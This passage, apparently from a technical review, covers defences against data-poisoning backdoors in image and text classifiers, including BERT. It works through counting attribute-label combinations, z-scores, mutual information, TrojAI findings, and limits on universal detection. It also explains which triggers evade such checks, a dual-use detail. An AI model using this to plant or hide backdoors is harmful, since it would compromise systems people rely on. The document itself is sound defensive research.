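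Jin and colleagues tested this method against 11 kinds of attack on seven networks and three sets of images. It flagged all the poisoned networks. For simple patch triggers, about 90% of the altered images received the attacker's label. For the hardest attack, which changes the style of the whole image, only 55% to 61% did, not far above the threshold. Neural Cleanse, which Wenger and colleagues had tried on ordinary objects, missed three of the 11 kinds of attack on every network.

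CatchBackdoor also handled large triggers better than Neural Cleanse. On AlexNet, a network for small colour images, the share of altered images with the attacker's label fell from 94% to 70% as the patch grew from 3 × 3 to 22 × 22 pixels. Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the backdoor at 10 × 10. Starting from random noise instead of clean images gave shares between 60% and 90%.

The method assumes that the attacker uses one trigger and one target label, and the tester needs full access to the network's weights. It performed worse than a competing method against some clean-label attacks, possibly because the path is less closely tied to the target label in those attacks. It also performed worse in deeper networks, where many neurons are redundant.

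The main experiments used poison fractions of 5% to 30%, at least 200 times the fraction in the road-sign dataset. This difference matters less than it would for a representativeness score, because the method examines the trained network, and a backdoor that works reliably may leave an equally strong path however few images installed it. The experiments do not show whether this holds in a large network with 250 poisoned images in a million.

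### Paths that the training data use

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data to find the trigger in an intrusion detection network, which classifies records of computer traffic as harmless or malicious. The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum "time to live", a number that limits how far a packet can travel. The original values were between 62 and 64. The researchers planted the trigger in 1% of about 1.9 million records and relabelled the malicious ones as harmless.

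For every record the network classified as harmless, the researchers calculated how much each input feature contributed to the answer, then grouped records with similar contributions. The two main clusters differed most in the time to live, which analysts would not normally expect to decide whether traffic is malicious. One cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66, and the other contained only three such records among more than 38,000.

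Removing the connections that this cluster used for that feature restored most of the network's accuracy. The network recognised 5% of malicious records with the trigger before the change and 91% afterwards, the same rate as for malicious records without the trigger.

This method needs no clean reference data and no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it works only if enough triggered samples are present. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a real correlation in the data, so an analyst has to judge whether the feature is plausible. They tested it on one dataset with backdoors they had planted. The trigger was a value of a recorded feature that never occurred in ordinary records, so a simple table of that feature's values would have listed it. A sticker in an image is harder to find, because the input features are pixels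 and the sticker can be anywhere.

### Inspecting finished models

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the largest programme on this problem, TrojAI, in 2019. Its teams inspected models after training, because many organisations get models from others and never see the training data. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, neither of which is a coverage score.

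In weight analysis, defenders look for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. This method is fast and works best on smaller models when defenders have reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

Trigger inversion, which CatchBackdoor and Neural Cleanse use, works backwards from the model to a pattern that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computation. Methods that worked for images also needed substantial changes before they worked for text.

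The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit them like a planted trigger. Detecting one reveals a real weakness, but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data.

Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. For large language models, they describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They recommend combining safeguards, including sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, and monitoring during operation.

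## Counting attribute combinations by label

Methods that search for a trigger inside a network can start only after training. Developers can check the training data alone, with less compute, by counting how often each combination of attributes occurs under each label. In a labelled dataset, a backdoor usually appears as a surplus of one label among the images that contain the trigger.

Completeness scores miss this evidence because they count each combination only once. Counting once makes sense for ordinary software, where a combination of settings that causes a fault usually causes it every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that machine learning models learn from repeated appearances in the training data, so a single example of a combination may not influence them. Backdoors also depend on repetition, as Souly and colleagues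 found with language models.

### Combination frequency differencing

In *Combination Frequency Differencing*, a draft NIST white paper, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) propose a procedure for counting combinations by class. The idea comes from fault location in software, where testers list the combinations of settings that occur in a failing test and in none of the passing ones. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) had already applied this to classifiers in *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*. They explained a classification by listing the combinations of features that occur in members of the chosen class and are absent or rare in everything else.

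For a dataset of labelled images, the procedure is:

1. Choose one label as the class, C, and treat the images with any other label as the non-class, N.
2. For each t-way combination, count the images in C that contain it and the images in N that contain it.
3. Divide each count by the number of images in its group. The results are the frequencies F_C and F_N.
4. Compare the two frequencies, either as a difference, F_C − F_N, or as a ratio, F_C ÷ F_N.
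5. List every combination above a chosen threshold. Kuhn and colleagues call these distinguishing combinations.

With ten labels, developers repeat the procedure ten times, with a different label as C each time.

The third step divides each count by the number of rows in its group, so groups of different sizes can be compared. In an example from the white paper, a combination occurs 40 times in 100 class rows and 60 times in 120 non-class rows, so the difference is 0.40 − 0.50, or −0.10. A negative value means the combination is more common outside the class.

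Kuhn and colleagues define the threshold in two ways. A combination is distinguishing under the first definition if F_C is more than T times F_N, and under the second if (F_C − F_N) ÷ F_C is greater than a number U between 0 and 1. The two definitions select the same combinations when T = 1 ÷ (1 − U). With T = 4, or U = 0.75, a combination found in 81% of the class and 20% of the non-class is distinguishing, but one found in 79% and 20% is not.

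Suppose the developers of the road-sign dataset have recorded which images show a yellow sticker, and the ten clean images with a sticker include one of each kind of sign. After poisoning, 251 of the 100,000 images labelled "speed limit" have a sticker, compared with nine of the 900,000 others, so F_C is 0.00251 and F_N is 0.00001. The difference is only 0.0025, but the ratio is 251. Before poisoning, both frequencies were 0.00001 and the ratio was 1.

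The difference is small because it can never exceed F_C, the share of the class that contains the combination, while the ratio has no such limit. A trigger in 250 of 100,000 images therefore cannot produce a difference much above 0.0025, just as it cannot change the total variation distance by more than the poison fraction.

### NIST's experiments

Kuhn and colleagues first used the method on physical unclonable functions, which are circuits for authenticating hardware. The circuits they studied take a 64-bit string and answer 0 or 1 depending on tiny manufacturing variations. If an outsider can predict the answers, the circuit is useless for authentication. The researchers treated the strings with answer 1 as the class and those with answer 0 as the non-class, and calculated the frequency difference for all 8,064 combinations of two bits. They compared the results with how well nine machine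 learning algorithms predicted the answers.

| Circuit design | Gap between highest and lowest difference | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 0.489 | 86.7% |
| Neural net | 0.383 | 63.6% |
| 8-bit shift register | 0.309 | 62.6% |
| 32-bit shift register | 0.248 | 57.3% |
| Uniform distribution | 0.216 | 56.8% |

The two columns rank the five designs in the same order, but five is a small sample. In a later workshop paper on these circuits, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) describe their results as preliminary.

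The result for the 8-bit shift register is closer to the search for a trigger. Most differences were small, but Kuhn and colleagues list 47 combinations whose differences stood out by more than three standard deviations. All 47 include bit 56, though nobody had told the program to look at that bit. This case is easier than a rare trigger because any two-bit combination occurs in about a quarter of random strings, so a strong association can produce a large difference.

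The white paper also turns the method into a classifier. It counts how many distinguishing combinations of each class a new item contains and predicts the class with more of them. On five of seven public datasets, its accuracy was within three percentage points of the best of nine standard algorithms. On the other two it was far ahead, at 97% against 77% for breast cancer and 99% against 73% for diabetes. These two large gains are weak evidence for the method, because those datasets have only eight or nine columns. A 4-way combination can therefore include about half the attributes, which Kuhn and colleagues say may lead to overfitting.

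In the 2025 study, Lanus and colleagues measured how unevenly combinations occur in training data and how this affects the trained model. In their pilot, which used one open-source dataset and several classical algorithms, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more skewed, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict which skews mattered. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) used distinguishing combinations to choose which features to keep, and this worked about as well as principal component analysis.

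None of these experiments was designed to find a backdoor, and the white paper has no test on poisoned data. The method is also unfinished. The paper by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) is still a draft, and NIST said in January 2025 that it was continuing to develop the method. The closest evidence on poisoned data comes from researchers who count single words by label in text data.

### Scoring a surplus

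A high ratio, such as 251, does not show how many images it is based on. If an object appears in only one image in the dataset, and that image happens to have the label "speed limit", then F_N is 0 and the object passes any threshold T. A large dataset contains many objects that occur only once.

A z-score solves this problem by comparing the surplus with the variation expected from chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

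Here n is the number of images with the attribute, p̂ is the share of those images with the label in question, and p₀ is the share of the whole dataset with that label. Of the 260 images with a sticker, developers would expect 26 to have the label "speed limit", with a standard deviation of about 4.8. They find 251, which is 46.5 standard deviations above the expected count.

Developers can do this calculation without outside reference data, because they compare stickered signs with the other signs in the same dataset. An attacker who doubles the number of stickers without favouring any label does not change the z-score much or create a backdoor.

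The z-score can also be high for harmless correlations. Suppose speed-limit signs are slightly more common on rural roads, as they might be in a real dataset, so that 12% of rural images have that label instead of 10%. With half a million rural images, that difference is far larger than chance would produce.

| Measure, with "speed limit" as the class | Yellow sticker | Rural road | Object seen once |
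|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the attribute | 260 | 500,000 | 1 |
| Of these, labelled "speed limit" | 251 (96.5%) | 60,000 (12%) | 1 (100%) |
| Expected number | 26 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Difference, F_C − F_N | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| Ratio, F_C ÷ F_N | 251 | 1.2 | no upper limit |
| z-score | 46.5 | 47.1 | 3.0 |

The rural roads rank first by difference, far ahead of the sticker. The object seen once ranks first by ratio, and the sticker and the rural roads have nearly equal z-scores. Only the sticker has both a high ratio and a high z-score, so developers need to set a threshold for each.

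The z-score also becomes unreliable for small counts. Three images with the same object, all labelled "speed limit", have a z-score of 5.2, which corresponds to a chance of about one in ten million under a normal distribution. The actual chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. For rare attributes, developers should calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution.

### Combinations that share one value

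Counting single attributes is enough for a one-object trigger. Counting 2-way combinations as well produces a recognisable pattern. If the poisoned images are spread evenly over weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, each of the ten pairs that include a sticker (sticker and rain, sticker and night, and so on) contains about 130 images and has a z-score of about 33. The sticker alone would top the list, followed by these ten pairs. As with bit 56, developers could find the cause by looking for the value that the entries share.

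The z-scores fall as t rises because each combination contains fewer images. For 3-way combinations with a sticker, the average is about 23. It therefore makes sense to start with single attributes and add larger combinations only for triggers that need them, such as the person, car and traffic light in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Developers should also look for shortages. In the bicycle example, the surplus of "speed limit" labels has a z-score of about 17 but a ratio of only 2.2. The shortage of "stop" labels is clearer, because no image with a bicycle has that label any more, which would almost never happen by chance. The NIST procedure lists combinations that are more common in the class, so it would not list this one with "stop" as the class, but the negative difference would still appear in a graph of all the differences.

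### Why mutual information stays small

Mutual information is a common way to summarise how strongly an attribute and a label are related. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p(a, y) × log₂ [ p(a, y) ÷ (p(a) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every attribute value a and label y. Each logarithm measures how far one pair departs from what independence would give, and the weight p(a, y) is the share of the dataset with that pair. Mutual information is therefore an average over all images. For the sticker and the label, the terms are:

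| Pair | Share of images | Logarithm | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker and "speed limit" | 0.000251 | 3.27 | 0.00082 |
| Sticker and any other label (nine pairs) | 0.000009 in total | −4.70 | −0.00004 |
| No sticker and any label (ten pairs) | 0.99974 in total | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0008 |

The uncertainty about the label is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and knowing whether a sign has a sticker removes about 0.02% of it. The logarithm for the trigger is close to its maximum of 3.32, but it is multiplied by a weight of one in 4,000. The harmless association between rural roads and speed-limit signs gives 0.0032 bits, four times as much as the sticker.

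A significance test would still detect the sticker easily. In a million images, chance alone would give a mutual information of about 0.0000065 bits, less than a hundredth of the observed value. But developers would miss the sticker if they ranked attributes by effect size or ignored effects below a fixed size.

The dataset-checking tool DataEval, whose completeness score appeared earlier, includes a measure of this type called Balance. According to DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a dataset is ready for training only if it is complete, representative, and balanced, where "balanced" means that the labels are independent of recorded factors such as weather or sensor. The Balance score is the mutual information between the label and a factor, divided by the smaller of their entropies (the uncertainty about each), and it ranges from 0 to 1.

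Dividing by the smaller entropy changes the result considerably. Stickers are so rare that the entropy of whether an image has one is only about 0.0035 bits, so the Balance score for a yes-or-no sticker factor is about 0.22.

| Measure | Yellow sticker | Rural road | Object seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.0008 | 0.0032 | 0.000003 |
| Balance score | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.16 |

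Balance is thus an average, but it could draw attention to the sticker if developers recorded the sticker as a separate factor. However, an object seen once would score nearly as high, and DataEval warns that the score is not adjusted for chance. The sticker's score also depends on how developers organise their records. Suppose the sticker is one value of a factor called "sign condition", in which 90% of signs are clean and almost 10% are dirty or faded. The uncertainty about the factor rises to 0.47 bits, and the score falls to about 0.002.

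DataEval also calculates the score for each label separately, which would help a reviewer. If the normalisation is the same, "speed limit" would again score 0.22 and each other label about 0.01.

Another DataEval tool, Parity, is less suited to rare triggers. It flags a factor only if its association with the label is statistically significant and Cramér's V, a measure of strength from 0 to 1, is above 0.3. The sticker passes the significance test with a statistic of about 1,080 against a threshold of about 17, but its Cramér's V is only about 0.05. The attacker would have to poison about 11,000 images, 1.1% of the dataset, to reach 0.3. Parity would at least warn that the sticker appears in fewer than five images under nine of the ten labels, but users could take that warning as a reason to disregard the factor.

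### Looking at the extremes

Averaging the results for many attributes also hides a trigger. Suppose developers record 1,000 attributes and calculate a z-score for each combination of attribute and label. With ten labels, that makes 10,000 scores. By chance, the average absolute value of the scores would be about 0.8 and the largest would be about 4. If one of the attributes were a poisoned sticker, the average would rise by less than 0.01, but the largest would rise to 46.5.

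When only a few of many scores contain a signal, testing the largest score works well if one signal is strong. If several signals are each too weak to stand out, a test can count how many scores are moderately extreme. Higher criticism, which David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed from an idea of John Tukey's, does this systematically. Suppose developers have 1,000 scores and convert each into the probability of getting a score at least that extreme by chance. If all the scores were due to chance, about ten of these probabilities would be below 0.01, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so finding 25 would be 4.8 standard deviations too many. Higher criticism repeats this comparison for every cut-off among the smaller probabilities and reports the largest result. It might detect an attack that divided the poison among many weak triggers, which a search for the largest score would miss. It indicates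 only that some of the scores are not due to chance, so developers would still have to find out which ones. The standard version also assumes that the scores are independent, but attributes of road scenes often occur together.

### Words as ready-made attributes

In text, every word can serve as an attribute, so developers do not have to decide which ones to record. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used the z-score above to look for accidental links between words and labels in language datasets, not poison. They argued that no single word should reveal the answer in a test of language understanding, since "amazing" can also appear in a negative film review.

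They tested SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose label indicates whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is one third. They scored each of the 28,000 words and set a threshold that accounts for that many tests, equivalent to a z-score of about 5. Many words exceeded it, including "for" and "to", which had the highest scores for the neutral label.

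Earlier researchers had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in the mutual information formula without its weight. Gardner and colleagues object that a strict ranking puts words that occur only once at the top, so researchers had to add arbitrary minimum counts. In the road-sign dataset, the object seen once would score 3.32 bits and rank above the sticker, which would score 3.27.

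The researchers also found that trained models pick up such links, even when nobody planted them. They gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, and compared words with high z-scores for a label to words with low ones. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral".

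In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the same score to poisoned text. They tested three attacks on four datasets, with a poison fraction of 20%. The attacks inserted rare words, inserted a whole sentence, or paraphrased the text into an unusual sentence structure. The researchers calculated a z-score for every word and label, and treated words more than 18 standard deviations from the mean score as suspicious. They then removed the training samples that contained a suspicious word and had the suspicious label. For the paraphrasing attack, they also scored grammatical patterns.

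The table shows the attack success rate on BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on each dataset, first without a defence and then after removing suspicious words and patterns. The percentages in brackets are for a model trained on clean data, which sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

| Dataset | No defence, average | Rare words, after removal | Inserted sentence, after removal | Sentence structure, after removal |
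|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.6% | 9.0% (9.0%) | 3.4% (2.9%) | 29.7% (16.9%) |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 99.9% | 32.8% (32.6%) | 37.1% (38.5%) | 59.3% (59.0%) |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.8% | 0.7% (0.6%) | 0.7% (0.7%) | 99.5% (4.1%) |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 99.7% | 5.6% (5.4%) | 5.2% (4.2%) | 19.1% (3.9%) |

The success rate of the two attacks that insert text fell to about the level of a clean model on all four datasets. Using words alone, the researchers found every sample poisoned with rare words. They removed almost no clean samples on three datasets, but 3.6% of them on AG News.

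The third attack was harder to stop. On AG News, He et al. removed about 93% of the poisoned articles, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Since 20% of the 108,000 articles were poisoned, about 1,550 poisoned articles would have remained. A few hundred poisoned samples can be enough for a backdoor, so a filter that finds most of them may not reduce the attack's success rate at all.

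Automatic filtering also removes clean samples. When the researchers filtered by both words and grammatical patterns, they discarded between 3.5% and 38% of them, depending on the dataset and attack. Accuracy on clean text fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. Developers of a safety-critical system might find such filtering harder to accept, because discarding a third of the images could empty some of the required cells.

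Counting words worked better than methods based on learned features when less of the data was poisoned. With 1% of QNLI poisoned by the third attack, activation clustering missed 99% of the poisoned samples, and a method that compared samples with clean validation data missed 72%. Counting words missed 0.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 87% to 4%. The result was weaker on film reviews, where counting words missed 17% of the poisoned samples and the attack success rate fell from 76% to 38%.

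Even 1% is 40 times the poison fraction in the road-sign dataset, and the z-score depends on the number of poisoned samples. For a trigger that always appears with the target label, the largest possible z-score is √(n × (1 − p₀) ÷ p₀). With two equally common labels, this is √n. The rare words in the film reviews appeared in about 13,500 samples, so their scores could reach about 116. A trigger in 250 samples could reach only about 16, and a threshold of 18 would probably miss it. With ten equally common labels, the maximum is 3√n, or about 47 for 250 samples. Developers therefore can't simply copy the threshold from the text experiments.

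These experiments support counting by label as a way to find poison when the counted features reflect the trigger. The attackers' triggers consisted of words or left traces in words, and He and colleagues had designed their features with known attacks in mind. For images, someone first has to turn each picture into a list of attributes that can be counted like words.

### A specification

An adapted coverage metric for the road-sign dataset could use the completeness check's attribute table with the label added. The thresholds below are a proposal based on the calculations above, and nobody has yet validated them on poisoned images.

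| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Input | One row per training image, with its label, its supplier and its recorded attributes, including objects on or near the sign |
| Counts | For every single attribute value and every 2-way combination, the number of images under each label |
| Expected count | Number of images with the combination × share of the whole dataset with the label |
| Probability threshold | Exact binomial probability below 0.01 ÷ number of counts |
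| Size threshold | Observed count at least 1.5 times the expected count, or at most two thirds of it |
| Output | A list ranked by probability, with the observed and expected counts and the images behind each entry |

Six attributes with two values each give 12 single values and 60 pairs, so with ten labels there are 720 counts. The probability threshold is then about 0.000014. An object seen once does not meet it, but an object seen in five images would if all five had the same label. The rural roads meet the probability threshold but not the size threshold, because their count of 60,000 is only 1.2 times the expected 50,000. The sticker meets both, with 251 images against 26 expected. The bicycle's surplus of "speed limit" labels and shortage of "stop" labels also meet both.

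Gardner and colleagues divided 0.01 by the number of counts, a correction that limits false alarms from chance. It does nothing about real associations, which ordinary datasets contain. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a set of test questions about common sense, applied the word-label score to its own data and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. It still found 83 suspicious words out of 3,852, although nobody had planted anything.

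A person therefore has to review the list before anyone removes data. The reviewer would first group entries that share a value, such as the sticker and the pairs that contain it, and then look at the images in each group, which number 260 for the sticker. If the labels look correct, the reviewer would check whether the association also occurs in images the developers collected themselves, and whether the surplus comes from a single supplier.

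Correcting wrong labels is better than deleting the images. Once relabelled, the 250 poisoned images would teach the network to ignore the sticker, whereas deleting them would leave only ten images with a sticker in the dataset. Developers should run the counts again after either change, because the AG News result shows that a partial clean-up may achieve little.

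## What counting by label cannot detect or decide

Counting by label puts the yellow sticker 46 standard deviations above chance, but the table has only six attributes, and one of them records stickers. A real dataset is likely to have many more attributes and many legitimate correlations between attributes and labels. It may have no column for the trigger, and some systems do not output labels to count by.

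### More combinations and higher thresholds

Suppose developers record 50 attributes with four values each. There are 19,600 ways to choose three attributes and 64 combinations of values for each choice, or about 1.25 million 3-way combinations. With ten labels, the developers have about 12.5 million counts to test. If they flagged every count that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, they would get about 125,000 flags from data without any real links. Dividing the 1% by the number of tests, as in the proposed specification, sets the threshold at about 6.0 standard deviations. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm anywhere in the table lowers it to about 5.8.

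A rare trigger such as the sticker passes either threshold easily. A trigger that is an ordinary combination of attribute values is a harder case. The table shows the scores for 250 poisoned images in a dataset of a million, assuming each attribute's values are equally common.

| Attributes in the trigger | Combinations | Tests with ten labels | Threshold (1% overall) | Clean images with the trigger | z-score of the poison |
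|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 4.4 | 250,000 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 19,600 | 196,000 | 5.3 | 62,500 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.25 million | 12.5 million | 6.0 | 15,600 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 59 million | 590 million | 6.6 | 3,900 | 11.6 |

With each added attribute, the threshold rises slowly, while the score roughly doubles because fewer clean images share the combination. Only the 4-way trigger clearly passes. The 3-way trigger scores about 5.9, between the two thresholds, so whether it is flagged would depend on chance. Either way, it would fail the size threshold, because its count is only 1.14 times the expected count and the specification requires 1.5.

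Dividing by the number of tests is stricter than necessary, and *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) describes it as very conservative when the number of combinations is huge. The tests also overlap, because every image of rain, night and heavy traffic is also an image of rain and night. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) notes that ignoring this overlap greatly reduces statistical power. To account for it, developers can use permutation testing, in which they shuffle the labels many times, note the highest score after each shuffle, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the shuffles exceed.

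Developers can also skip combinations that are too rare ever to be significant, using Tarone's trick, which *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) explains. With 12.5 million tests and ten equally common labels, a surplus needs at least ten images to be significant. Nine images all labeled "speed limit" would occur by chance one time in a billion, which just misses the threshold. Many combinations in a real dataset are rare, so the trick could remove most of the tests, but removing 90% of them would lower the threshold only from about 6.0 to 5.65.

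### Whether a common trigger can work

A backdoor with such a common trigger might not work. The images with the 3-way trigger include about 1,560 correctly labelled stop signs and 250 stop signs that the attacker added with the label "speed limit". If the network cannot otherwise tell the two groups apart, it makes the fewest mistakes by answering "stop", which is right for 86% of them.

The attacker would need more than 1,560 poisoned images for "speed limit" to become the more common label. With 1,600, the z-score would be about 36 and the count would be about 1.8 times the expected count, so the specification would flag the combination. Chen and colleagues avoided the contradiction by changing the label of every image with their combination of objects, but that leaves an obvious shortage of the original label.

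Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give a mathematical version of this argument. In their model there are two labels, and each input is a list of numbers. The attacker shifts a share ρ of the inputs by a fixed amount, the trigger, and gives them the target label. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast with more data as the error of an unpoisoned model on clean inputs. They prove a lower limit for the error on triggered inputs:

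error on triggered inputs ≥ C₁ × [(1 − ρ) × g]^β − C₂ × R^(α/β)

Here g measures how common clean inputs with the other label are in the region the trigger moves an input to. R is the poisoned model's error on data like its own training data, which normally shrinks as the dataset grows. The remaining symbols are constants that depend on the clean data and on how the researchers measure error. If g is well above zero, the error on triggered inputs cannot fall to zero, however much data the model is trained on. A tiny poison fraction does not help the attacker, because 1 − ρ is then almost 1 and the lower limit on this error is close to its highest value.

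A trigger works well, by contrast, when it moves inputs to a region with almost no clean data. In a simulation with two groups of points, the error on triggered inputs fell as the trigger grew larger, and was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which the clean data varied least. The researchers also tested patches of increasing brightness on CIFAR-10 images. The model gave the attacker's answer for 87% of the triggered images at a pixel value of 15 out of 255, and for 99% at a value of 30.

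The theory therefore suggests that the triggers that counting by label handles worst are also the least likely to work. But it assumes a fixed shift, two labels and a poison fraction that stays constant as the dataset grows. Wang, Kundu and colleagues do not determine what happens when the fraction shrinks towards zero, but suspect that it depends on the data and the learning algorithm. The road-sign dataset, with one poisoned image in 4,000, is closer to that case.

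The theory also implies that a very faint change can be enough to act as a trigger if clean data never vary in that respect. Such a change is unlikely to be on anyone's list of attributes.

The limited experiments with text agree with the theory. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four trigger words of similar meaning in film reviews, with 5% of the data poisoned, and the backdoor was stronger when the word was rarer in the original reviews. In experiments by He and colleagues, even very common words worked as triggers when 20% of the data was poisoned, with attack success rates above 99%. The column headings in their results appear to be swapped. At that fraction, the poisoned samples can outnumber the clean ones that contain the word, and counting words by label still reduced the success rate to 5–9%.

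### Links that nobody planted

Real links between words and labels become easier to detect as a dataset grows, and no correction for the number of tests removes them. Gardner and colleagues model these links as arising when the people collecting examples discard some of those in which a certain word occurs with a certain label. If there are two equally common labels and people discard a share r of these examples, the other label makes up 1 ÷ (2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word. For r = 10%, this is 52.6% instead of 50%.

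| Examples with the word | Typical z-score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 |

More data from the same process makes a link between a word and a label more certain but does not weaken it, so a developer should expect a long list of such links from any large dataset, including one that has not been poisoned. *idSCD* (2026) treats these links as a dataset's fingerprint and tries to tell from a trained model's links whether the model was trained on a particular dataset.

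Some entries have a harmless explanation that developers can check. Bicycles and stop signs may both be more common in cities, for example, so bicycles would appear with the label "stop" more often than expected. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* presents a method for finding combinations linked to the labels after accounting for a recorded category. If the category is road type, the method compares only images from the same kind of road, and the bicycle drops off the list. The sticker would stay on it, because the poisoned images make it appear with the label "speed limit" more often than expected on both urban and rural roads.

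A linked feature's rarity can also mislead a reviewer. *CKBP v2* judged its 83 suspicious words harmless to the quality of its test set partly because they were rare. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where a rare word affects few answers. But a rare backdoor trigger can still be dangerous, because the attacker can put it in an input at any time.

Testing the trained model does not separate planted links from natural ones either, because natural trojans like those in the TrojAI programme are widespread. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched models trained normally on clean data and found counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor, including patches that change an image classifier's answer.

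### Why no test can identify a planted link in general

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is a problem of definition. Classical statistical methods can find planted samples because they assume something about the clean ones, for example that they follow a bell curve, which makes a sample far from the centre suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like. The cats with hats in Khaddaj and colleagues' example are plausible pictures with correct labels, and anyone proposing a method that flagged them would have to explain why it did not flag every other rare object that occurs mostly with one label.

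Every defence must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some assume the trigger is small. Others assume poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned images have correct labels. Methods that guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned samples assume a model can do well using only features that occur in many samples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since many useful features are rare. Counting by label also assumes that somebody has recorded the trigger, and that few enough clean images contain it for the poison to change the mix of labels noticeably.

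*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on detectors that must work against every possible attack. If the number of possible samples is infinite, such a detector can do no better than guessing in the worst case, even if it has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. If the number is finite, keeping the error rate at or below a given level requires a training set of at least a certain size. For a dataset of US traffic-sign images, an error rate of 10% would require more than 10^369,904 training samples, even if poisoned and clean data hardly overlap. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only in the tens.

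Recording attributes shrinks the number of possible samples, because images with identical rows count as the same sample. With 50 four-valued attributes and ten labels, there are about 10^31 possible rows, and the same formula still gives a minimum of about 10^14 images. With the road-sign dataset's five attributes, the sticker and ten labels, there are only 640 possible rows, and the formula no longer rules out a universal detector. But Pichler and colleagues' guarantee that one exists would require about 30 trillion images at a poison fraction of 0.025%, so neither result settles whether a table of this size has one.

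These results do not conflict with the sticker's high score, because they concern a detector that has to catch everything, and the paper stresses that detection can work in specific cases. The paper also criticises the research on defences, because most studies test only poisoned models and do not report how often a defence flags a clean one. Developers who adopt the specification should also run it on data they trust and record how long the list is.

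### What a reviewer has to decide

A reviewer can decide whether a link between a feature and a label is acceptable without knowing how it arose. A sticker on a sign should not make the answer "speed limit" more likely, whether the link came from an attacker, a careless annotator or coincidence. In each case, the remedy is to correct the labels and add images.

Asking whether stickers should predict the label also covers clean-label attacks. A reviewer would still object if all 250 stickers were on real speed-limit signs.

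Natural links can do damage too, even without an attacker. *SpurBreast* (2025) builds a link between patients' ethnicity and the presence of a tumour into a set of breast MRI scans. A model that relies on this link can do well in training and validation but worse on a separate set of 150 patients for whom the link does not hold.

The simplest rule is to accept no link between an attribute and a label. Gardner and colleagues take that position for tests of language understanding, but concede that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews. For road signs, shape and colour should predict the label, a sticker should not, and people could disagree about whether a rural road should. Developers could state in advance, for every attribute in the table, whether it may predict the label. Otherwise a reviewer working through a long list might accept an odd link because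 it looks like the ones before it.

Reviewers can shorten the list by checking which links affect the model's answers. *UNMASK* (2026) notes that a trained text classifier may rely on only some of the links in its data. It looks for links first, then checks whether the model relies on them. For the road-sign classifier, developers could add stickers to pictures of stop signs and see whether the answers change. A link that the model ignores is less urgent, although it could start to matter after retraining.

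The origin of a link still matters because, if somebody planted it, the same supplier may have planted others that the table does not show, and repairing this one would not be enough. The supplier column in the specification gives a clue, but a surplus from one supplier could reflect where that supplier took its photographs. Investigators would have to look at how the images were collected and who handled them.

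### Where the list of attributes comes from

All of this depends on having a column that reflects the trigger. He and colleagues showed how much the choice of columns matters by repeating the same test on the same poisoned film reviews with different features. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering.

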